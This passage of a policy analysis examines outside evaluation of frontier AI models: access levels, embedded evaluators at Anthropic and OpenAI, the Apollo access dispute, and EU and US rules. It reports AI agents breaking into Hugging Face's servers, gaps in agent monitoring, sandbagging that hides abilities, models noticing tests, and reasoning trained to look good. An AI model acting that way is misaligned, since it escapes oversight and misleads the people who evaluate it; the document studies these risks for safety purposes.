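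For AL3, evaluators could work at the developer's offices until better remote tools exist. A company that can't protect a model from a few vetted evaluators under supervision probably can't protect it from its own employees either. So if a company objects that even on-site access is too dangerous, it has a strong reason to delay using the model until its security improves, and a much weaker reason to go ahead without the evaluators.

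### Should the company choose the level?

A company that chooses its own level of access can pick one that is unlikely to produce bad news. The agreement to hire auditors by the end of December doesn't remove this problem. It is part of a nonbinding accord, according to Semafor (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and a deadline for hiring auditors doesn't guarantee how much they will see.

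Simply publishing each audit's assurance level would help. AVERI wants every audit report to state this level and any access the company refused. If an audit of a model like GPT-6 Astra reached only AL1, customers and officials could see this and ask why.

AVERI would go further and set up a body to inspect the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. The new body could take away the accreditation of auditors who did poor work. At AAL-3, someone other than the company being audited would also have to pay the auditors. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count this against it. These protections are sensible, but a new oversight body would take time to build and would probably need new laws to give it power.

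Companies could specify in their frameworks which access level goes with each capability threshold. OpenAI, for example, could promise AL2 for any model that might reach High and AL3 for any that might reach Critical. Because the promise would cover models that only might reach a threshold, evaluators would get access before anyone had settled whether the model had crossed it. The company could later weaken the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its commitments to pause, but outsiders could compare the two versions and see what it had removed.

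## Can a few evaluators working inside a company stand in for wider outside access?

A company that doesn't trust interfaces or secure enclaves to protect its most dangerous model can bring evaluators inside the company instead. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get roughly the access an employee has to the developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices.

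In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host evaluators inside their companies. If a few people working there can find the serious problems, a company has much less reason to give anyone else deep access.

### How embedding changes the trade-off

Jacob Charnock, who led the January paper on access levels, also led *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation GovAI. It argues that placing evaluators inside a company can both deepen their access and improve security. Remote evaluators need login details that work over the internet, so a break-in at a small nonprofit could expose the developer's model. Evaluators on site can use company laptops in a supervised room, and the company can log what they open and check what they take away.

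Other fields already let outsiders inspect sensitive material under restrictions. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices and can read a bank's systems but not change them. In American patent cases, reviewers read the other side's source code on a secured computer and can't take copies away.

But evaluators in the building may also overhear conversations or learn how engineers solve problems unrelated to the assessment. A company can reduce this risk by keeping them away from unrelated work and making them wait before they join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point out that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could in some respects pose less risk than employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

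Embedded evaluators can test the systems a company uses, which change too often for a copy to stay accurate. They can ask the engineer who built a safeguard why it works as it does and check the answer against the records. They already know the systems and have permission to investigate if something goes wrong.

Having evaluators work inside a company takes staff time on both sides and creates legal risks for the company. A court may demand documents that an evaluator holds, as when a US federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company that agrees to one accepts risks that its less careful rivals avoid. Charnock and colleagues think developers mostly have to accept the risk of embarrassment, because an assessment that could never find anything wrong would not reassure anyone.

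### Designing an assessment

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions for a developer and its evaluators to settle.

| Question | Main options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of the company's AI agents, limits on what those agents can do, the alignment of its models | At least all three |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
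| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, permanently | Permanently |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after set events, unannounced | If they can't stay permanently, on a schedule and after serious incidents |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four before starting |
| What do they publish? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | Detailed reports at least every three months |
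| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually government |

All three subjects concern a company's use of AI in its own work. Internal agents may be able to reach model weights or start training runs, often with fewer safeguards than a public product has. An outsider who can only query the released model cannot know what those agents are allowed to do.

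There are good reasons for evaluators to stay permanently. A team with three weeks may have to drop an unexpected finding to finish on time, and its conclusions may soon be out of date. If the developer decides when to invite evaluators, it can choose a time when it expects good results. The United States stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and bank examiners work permanently at the largest banks.

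The main drawback is that evaluators who spend years sharing an office with the people they assess may become reluctant to criticise them. Charnock et al. suggest rotating the evaluators or having their colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings. The field may not have enough qualified people for rotation, so outside review is probably the easier remedy for now.

They also recommend that developers grant any request for relevant information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they should explain to the evaluators. This matters because nobody can list in advance everything an investigation will need.

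### Two early trials

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of an AI company's internal systems in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic fixed one of them within a day.

One person learned a lot in three weeks. METR thought one of the flaws would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that working inside helped. But the trial covered only part of the monitoring system, and METR's account doesn't mention any test of whether staff responded to warnings quickly enough.

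The next engagement followed an accident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. In July and August, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, visited OpenAI to investigate the agents' behaviour. They had planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to extra visits when they had more questions.

The evaluators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. About 10% of the original agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. The evaluators could question OpenAI's staff, which few outsiders can do, but they could not look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure or query the model involved, as a paying customer can with a public model.

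METR and Redwood Research also tested how well OpenAI monitored its agents, as METR reported in October. Two researchers had deep access for three weeks and found several gaps in the monitoring.

### The September pledges

In September, leaders of frontier AI companies called for controlling the pace of AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators and promised an outside team ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

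Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training as well as before release. It named no partner and set no terms of access, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*.

In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). But access to a company's data and staff does not necessarily include its unreleased models, as METR's November study of Anthropic's research showed.

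### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. These could include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff, and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training.

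Apollo's task is the largest that OpenAI has given details about. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. If all six work full time, they will have about 100 person-weeks, more than thirty times what METR had in its first trial at Anthropic.

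METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including problems the company's own tests may have missed. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and examine checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of the company's monitoring.

Goodfire, which studies the internals of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but its main purpose is to help the company, so it is a weak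 substitute for an independent check.

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention the pledge. OpenAI's description of the programme supports Mowshowitz's reading, since "some of the same internal resources" is less than an employee's access. But OpenAI called this a first phase, and two months is a short time to set up an unfamiliar arrangement, so the pledge is so far unfulfilled rather than broken.

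### The dispute over Apollo's access

In December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Chen was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks continued. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

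Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. In a memo quoted by Faisal, they wrote that OpenAI gave less access than it had announced in November, and that the announcement itself had fallen short of Altman's promise. EconoTimes also reports that Transluce did not consider its own access "employee-like".

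If Meinke's description is accurate, Nightingale is right about the November announcement. OpenAI had said that Apollo's first stage would cover selected public and unreleased models, monitoring systems, and flagged behaviour. One part of one model's training is much less than that. Chen disputes the description but, in the remarks Faisal quotes, did not say how much access OpenAI had intended to give. The talks may still lead to wider access.

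The dispute is also a reason to settle access rights before evaluators start work, as Charnock and colleagues recommend. Apollo has six people and four months, but they will get little done if OpenAI spends much of that time deciding what they may see.

### From access to evidence

Even full access would not have guaranteed a useful result. The think tank Brookings makes this point in the title of a September 2026 article, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, and asks there how to make sure the results of such access are useful. An evaluator can spend a year in a company's office, read thousands of documents and leave with little more than an impression. To produce evidence, the evaluator needs a definite claim, a test that could prove it wrong, and a record of the result.

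In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo argues that a developer can continue safely only if it can confidently make four claims. Under Apollo's proposed design, evaluators would try to verify or disprove each one.

| Developer's claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer | A training task that rewarded the model for getting around its overseers |
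| Strong tests find no tendency towards subversion | A realistic test in which the model tries it |
| The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally | One genuine attempt in the records |
| The company would detect subversive reasoning | A planted example that the monitors miss |

The right-hand column gives illustrations, not Apollo's own tests. Each item is a single discovery, which can be enough to disprove a claim, but verifying a claim requires far more access. Suppose OpenAI's agents produce 10 million transcripts during the assessment, and Apollo reads a random 10,000 without finding an attempt at subversion. By the rule used earlier for queries, Apollo could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 transcripts contain an attempt that its readers would recognise, which could still mean about 3,000 transcripts across the full 10 million.

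Apollo may find a serious problem even if it sees only one part of one model's training. But if it finds none, it will have learned almost nothing about how OpenAI's models behave in daily use. This limit is the strongest reason to take Nightingale's warning seriously.

A good design also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the results. Apollo itself warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on real decisions.

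### The Forum's minimum conditions

Six days after Altman's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out five conditions that outsiders should expect such arrangements to meet. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Some other signatories work for organisations that do this kind of evaluation, so they have an interest in favourable terms. The table compares the five conditions with OpenAI's pilot.

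| The Forum's condition | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, keep editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and get no payment that depends on their findings | The protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods; Goodfire's role resembles contract work |
| Several organisations take part, with different views and expertise | Four organisations |
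| Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings and access | Apollo can explain the limits on its work; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including secure funding | The protocols cover disputes |
| Evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees | Transluce says it did not; Apollo and OpenAI disagree about Apollo's access |

OpenAI does best on the number of organisations and worst on the access it gives them. Anthropic may be the opposite. It has given METR employee-level access, but it would depend heavily on METR's judgement if it invited nobody else.

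The Forum also says that embedded evaluations should complement wider access for independent researchers, not replace it.

### What a small team cannot replace

Hardly anyone else can repeat an embedded evaluator's work, because they would need the same access to the same systems, which the company may have changed since the result was reported. This matters because even good evaluators make mistakes. In the sandbagging game, researchers could identify the blue team's mistakes only because they had built the models and knew the right answers, which nobody has at an AI company.

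A small team also brings a limited range of methods. Sheshadri's team found that some simple black-box tools outperformed white-box tools that one might have expected to do better. A company that had embedded only specialists in model internals might never have discovered this.

The earlier invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a missed flaw does 40 units of harm and a leak does 100. The company embeds five evaluators. Working inside doubles each one's chance of finding the flaw to 20%, and on-site security cuts each one's chance of causing a leak to 0.1%.

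Now suppose instead that the five use the same methods, which can't detect half of the flaws a model might have. Each has a 40% chance of finding a flaw in the other half, so each one's average chance is still 20%. Finally, the company adds 20 outsiders who only send queries, each with a 2% chance of finding a flaw of either kind.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Chance of finding the flaw | Total expected harm |
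|---|---|---|
| 20 outsiders with deep remote access | 88% | 14.4 |
| 5 embedded evaluators with different methods | 67% | 13.6 |
| 5 embedded evaluators with the same methods | 46% | 22.1 |
| The same 5, plus 20 outsiders who only query | 64% | 15.3 |

Five on-site evaluators who use different methods do slightly better overall than 20 with remote access, because they are much less likely to cause a leak. But if the five all use the same methods, total expected harm rises by more than 60%, and hiring more people who use those methods could never raise the chance of finding the flaw above 50%. Using the 20 outsiders removes most of the extra harm, even though each has a far smaller chance of finding the flaw.

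Embedded teams are also likely to study questions that they and their hosts already consider important. Apollo and METR are looking mainly for models that deceive or escape control, and Charnock and colleagues chose their three subjects for similar reasons. These dangers are serious, but a researcher more worried about how chatbots gradually influence users' opinions may not be invited in. With wider access, such researchers can start work without first persuading a company that the question matters.

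Evaluators inside a company may also see more cautious behavior than ordinary users do, because a company laptop and login could reveal many of the signs that made models more cautious in Transluce's study. The effect was small, but it is a good reason to have some people test the same models from ordinary accounts.

### Can evaluators stay independent of their host?

Evaluators already depend on AI companies for access, timing and the terms of confidentiality agreements, as Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* points out, and the two groups overlap in people and culture. Working inside a company increases this dependence, because the company provides the evaluators' desks, laptops and logins and can take them away.

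Critics disagree about which threat to evaluators' independence matters most. A reader commenting on Gabriel Alfour's *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* defends the movement of staff between companies and evaluators as unavoidable when expertise is so rare, but finds it much more worrying that evaluators may fear losing access if they speak out. The reader seems right, because a former employee can still be a harsh critic, while an organisation whose work depends on one company's permission always has a reason to be careful.

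So far, the evaluators have been willing to speak up. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence for its own conclusions, and Apollo complained publicly about OpenAI less than three weeks into a four-month project. Neither case involved a finding that could delay a valuable release, which would be the hardest test of that willingness.

Employees may be more cautious than evaluators. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions out of evaluators' sight. OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, by his account over communications with METR. Whether or not the company had good grounds, the firing could also lead his colleagues to say less. Clear written rules about what staff may tell evaluators would help both sides.

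### What only people inside can find

Some limits of wider access remain no matter how many outside researchers have it. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. For example, academics with accounts could query a model for a year without learning whether anyone reads the warnings from the company's monitors.

Training can also leave problems that are hard to see in the finished model. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may later learn to hide such reasoning, so that the released version shows no trace of it. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on the model's written reasoning in 8% of training episodes. This could teach a model to write reasoning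 that looks good instead of revealing what it is doing. An evaluator can find such an error directly in the training records, but would probably never suspect it from the model's answers alone.

A company's own figures can be misleading, too. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring leaves out less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but a gap in coverage kept the company from identifying the Hugging Face breach. An outsider reading the figure would have had little reason to doubt it.

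These examples make a strong case for embedded evaluators, but wider access is still needed. Embedded evaluators can best find out what happened in training and whether the company follows its own rules. In studying how a model behaves, a larger and more varied group has advantages that a few people can't match, even with excellent access.

An embedded team could share some of its advantages with people outside. Charnock and colleagues suggest that early projects could begin with evaluators writing tests for developers to run on their own checkpoints. Similarly, an embedded team could run a university lab's test on an unreleased model and send back the scores. The lab would not see the model's internals and would have less freedom than the team to follow up a surprising answer. But it could decide for itself which questions were worth asking, including ones nobody inside had thought of.

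## Do laws require more independent evaluation of riskier models?

Evaluators can work inside a company only as long as the company wants them there. A law could give them a right to be there and require companies to show outsiders more of a riskier model. The European Union has gone further than the United States, though it leaves much of the judgement about risk to the developer. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will check whether a company has followed the law, not what its models can do. California, New York and the US federal government don't require outside evaluation.

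| Rules | What brings a company or model under them | Outside scrutiny | Who enforces them | Does scrutiny grow with measured capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | "Systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Independent tests before release, and access afterwards | European Commission, under the AI Act | Partly |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | State attorney general | No |
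| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | The same compute and revenue figures | None required | State attorneys general | No |
| Federal order of June 2026 | The most advanced models, if developers agree | Government testing for up to a month before release | Nobody | Unclear |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Signing it, as six companies did | An external auditor or evaluator | Nobody | No |

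Operations are the arithmetic steps in a model's training, a rough proxy for its capability.

### Tests before release in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could do large-scale harm because they match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers one way to show that they are meeting these duties. Signing is voluntary, and following the code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. According to notes by AI for Less Suffering that quote the Commission, the signatories include Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security.

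That chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, contains the rules on outside evaluation. Under Appendix 3.5, a signatory must have both its own staff and qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk separately. Four risks always count as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Evaluators are independent only if they don't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. An organisation that earned most of its income from one AI company would struggle to qualify.

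Under Appendix 3.4, the evaluators must have "adequate" access, which can include activations, gradients, output probabilities, the chain of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must also have relevant information, enough computing power, and time to design, run and repeat their tests, usually at least 20 business days.

These duties are firmer than the promises of outside testing in the companies' own frameworks. Even in the framework it wrote with the code in mind, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from external experts. OpenAI either intends to do more than it wrote or expects to rely on one of the code's exemptions.

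### How much access is "appropriate"?

Appendix 3.4 qualifies its list of possible access with "as appropriate", but Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't explain what this means in practice. A measure can be appropriate if it follows best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. They match these standards to their three access levels: black-box access (AL1) is best practice, grey-box access (AL2) is the state of the art, and white-box access (AL3) is more innovative. They expect the match to change as practice improves.

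This gives officials and evaluators something definite to check. But it doesn't require deeper access for more dangerous models, because the three standards rank methods by how advanced they are, and a company could meet the lowest one for its riskiest model.

Two other passages come closer to making that link. One is in the code's opening recitals, where signatories accept that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If Charnock and colleagues' match is right, evaluators should normally get AL2, and AL1 should be enough only when it can conclusively rule out the risk. The sandbagging experiments showed that querying alone can rarely rule out a hidden ability.

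The other passage, on elicitation, requires evaluations to use state-of-the-art techniques, such as fine-tuning, to bring out what a model can do and reduce the chance that it deceives the testers. Outside evaluators have to meet the same standard as the company's staff. If they can only send the model prompts, they can hardly meet it when the model may be sandbagging.

There is a good case that the code already entitles evaluators of a new frontier model to fine-tune it. But recitals guide how people read the code and don't create separate duties, and the word "often" leaves room for exceptions. A company could also cite the sentence on considering the security risks of deeper access. That sentence also calls for signatories to put appropriate security measures in place for the evaluation, which suggests they should try controls before cutting access.

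### Can a developer exempt its own model?

A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025 or have gone through the code's full risk assessment. The signatory must also know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

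The new model must then meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm in question. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Finally, the developer must not know of any difference between the models that could be expected to materially increase the risk.

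This exemption matches outside evaluation to risk when a model's added capabilities show up in testing. A model that could break into networks its predecessor could not would fail the cyberattack benchmark, so the developer would have to bring in outside evaluators. A cheaper update with the same abilities would pass, leaving scarce evaluators free for other work.

The exemption works badly when a model has abilities that its benchmark scores don't reveal. Suppose a new model scores 26% on dangerous biology and its safe reference model scores 30%, but the new model's knowledge has been suppressed rather than removed, as in some models that Che and colleagues tested. A developer that looked only at the scores could conclude that the new model was safer and needed no outside tests, although outsiders with permission to fine-tune it might have found the suppressed knowledge within hours. The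 code is meant to prevent this by requiring developers to run the benchmarks with proper elicitation. But if a developer's elicitation is poor, the exemption lets it skip the outside evaluators who would be most likely to notice.

Small gains could also add up. It is unclear whether a model that skipped outside evaluation under this exemption can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, a developer could release ten updates without any outside evaluation, each scoring 3% higher than the last, and the final model would score about 34% higher than the original (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). The Commission could prevent this by requiring developers to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders evaluated.

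A developer is also excused if it can't find qualified evaluators. It must start looking early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must promptly notify any qualified evaluators it finds. If the search fails, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is stricter than OpenAI's promise to use third parties "when available and feasible", because the developer has to make a real search. But qualified evaluators will probably be hardest to find for the most unusual abilities, so this exemption may apply most often where outside tests matter most. The search also takes time. A call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing would take eight weeks.

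Both exemptions weaken the link between a model's risk and the independent evaluation it must undergo, but the one for similar models weakens it more because developers can use their own tests to determine whether anyone else evaluates the model. They have the same incentives as when they judge whether their model has crossed a threshold. A safer rule would let developers add scrutiny on their own judgement but require an outsider's agreement to reduce it.

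### Access after release

Under Measure 3.5, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market. The access covers the most capable version on sale, its chain of thought, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. Signatories can provide access through an interface, on their premises or on their own hardware. They may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who behave responsibly.

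Academics could benefit a great deal from this. A biologist whose questions Fable blocks could, in principle, apply to study the version without those blocks. Companies must publish suitable criteria for judging applications, so rejected applicants would at least know the criteria.

The code lets companies set different criteria, security measures and numbers of evaluators for each version. A developer could therefore admit 50 people to the public model and 5 to the helpful-only one, following the pattern of biosafety laboratories. But the measure doesn't mention activations or fine-tuning, and it applies only to models on the market, so it wouldn't cover an internal model like Anthropic's Model 2. The exemption for similarly safe models also applies here.

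### Can the Commission enforce this?

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to request information, demand access to models and recall them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that hasn't signed the Code of Practice still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

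Before releasing a model, signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report describing the access and resources that outside evaluators had, and whether their findings influenced the decision to release it. A developer that claimed its model was similarly safe must also justify that claim. Officials can therefore find out if evaluators could only query the model and had just a week to do it, or if they had no role. This limits developers' ability to exempt themselves from outside evaluation, provided that someone reads the reports closely.

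The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter doubted that the AI Office had enough staff and supported expanding its safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that the 10²⁵ compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, although they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. The threshold is fixed, so more ordinary models exceed it as training compute grows. Without better criteria, regulators and evaluators could spend much of their time on models no longer near the frontier.

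### What three US states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. The main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The duties don't increase when a model turns out to be more dangerous, and a well-funded company with little revenue avoids the heaviest ones whatever it builds.

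California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires these companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far third-party evaluators took part, but they can comply by reporting that none did. They must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries cover models the public may never see, but each company writes its own. New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it close to California's law. Neither state requires an outside audit, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

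An Illinois law, SB 315, requires more independent evaluation of riskier models. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). No company has had to undergo an audit under the law yet.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may make them work on its premises and forbid them to copy or remove anything. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Auditors must also have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

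Under the Act, giving a third party a model mainly for research or evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can give evaluators early access without triggering the reports that accompany a release.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Skipping the audit is a violation, but the maximum first fine is only about what AVERI expects a moderately thorough company audit to cost. A large developer would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

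### Auditing compliance and examining a model

Illinois auditors will check whether a company has complied with the law and followed its own framework. The law lists what the framework must cover, including the company's thresholds and its use of third parties, but leaves most of the content to the company.

Suppose a company writes that it will use outside testers "where appropriate", then decides they aren't appropriate for its new model and reports that none took part. An auditor could find full compliance even if the model had an undiscovered dangerous ability. A rival that promised two months of outside testing and delivered six weeks would get a worse report. The audit may therefore give companies a reason to promise less, though they must publish and justify any material change to their frameworks.

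A compliance audit can still find problems in a company's internal practices that no test of the model would reveal. The table compares what each method would probably find.

| Problem | Audit of compliance | Examination of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Staff skipped a test that the framework requires | Likely to find it in the records | Unlikely to find it |
| The company misreported a test result | Likely, by comparing the report with the data | Possible, by repeating the test |
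| Safety filters were off for some users | Likely, if auditors check the logs | Unlikely |
| The framework omits an important danger | Possible, but it may not break any rule | Possible, if evaluators look for the danger |
| The model hides an ability | Unlikely | Possible, especially with fine-tuning |

Illinois auditors can see whatever is "reasonably necessary", so they might argue that they need the model itself to check a particular claim. But the Act doesn't mention queries, fine-tuning or activations, and a company could reasonably answer that an audit of its compliance needs only documents and interviews.

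A dangerous discovery doesn't trigger a requirement for outside testing either. A company must tell the state within 72 hours if its model uses deception to get around the company's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. But the company doesn't have to let anyone else examine the model. The simplest improvement would be to require each framework to specify a minimum level of outside access for models that might have crossed a threshold. Auditors could then check that evaluators had received that access.

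### What the federal government asks for

The federal government can test models before release, but only if developers agree. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department, made voluntary agreements with several developers for early access, according to EY. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for the government to examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, Newsday (2026) reports.

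An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days. Trump delayed signing it after industry objections, including from the investor and former White House adviser David Sacks, according to PPC Land (2026). A month has about 21 working days, so the shorter period is close to what the EU code treats as suitable for most tests, but it would leave little time for the slow methods that deeper access allows.

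The framework was still confidential in September, so nobody outside the process could tell how access depended on a model's danger. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups urged Trump to publish it. They have a strong case, because the government has good reason to keep its findings about weapons secret but much less reason to hide the rules for choosing which models to test.

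On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House accord. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls over its models, a team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to oversee it all. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

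According to Stan, the companies agreed on dates in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

This order is awkward because the auditors arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to check, and they may end up advising on those standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this kind of conflict, since a firm that helped design a company's controls is in a poor position to judge them. Desai also objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what independence requires, so one company could commission a thorough review and another a narrow one, and both would have met their commitments.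 Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the objection is correct. The accord also sets no minimum level of access for any model, dangerous or not.

### Proposals for stronger laws

Some members of Congress want to make testing compulsory. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from releasing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The programme would test the models themselves, though coverage would again depend on compute. A separate discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, refers to catastrophic risks in its definitions, but as a draft it imposes no duties.

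*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for federal legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and controls on the pace of frontier development. Anthropic has begun to follow them voluntarily. Amodei sensibly lists embedded evaluators separately from testing and auditing, because each can find problems that the others miss. But Amodei is too generous in saying that the White House accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, because an external auditor may never get anything like an employee's access.

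Industry is divided over the Illinois law. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, while the trade group Chamber of Progress called its audits "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. The complaint has some force, because the Act tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards, and auditing frontier AI is so new that few exist. Lawmakers responded by clarifying who may audit and what an audit should include, and by moving the start from 2027 to 2028, Rewind 93.5 reports. That leaves a year to write standards, and companies will have more reason to help now that the audits have a start date.

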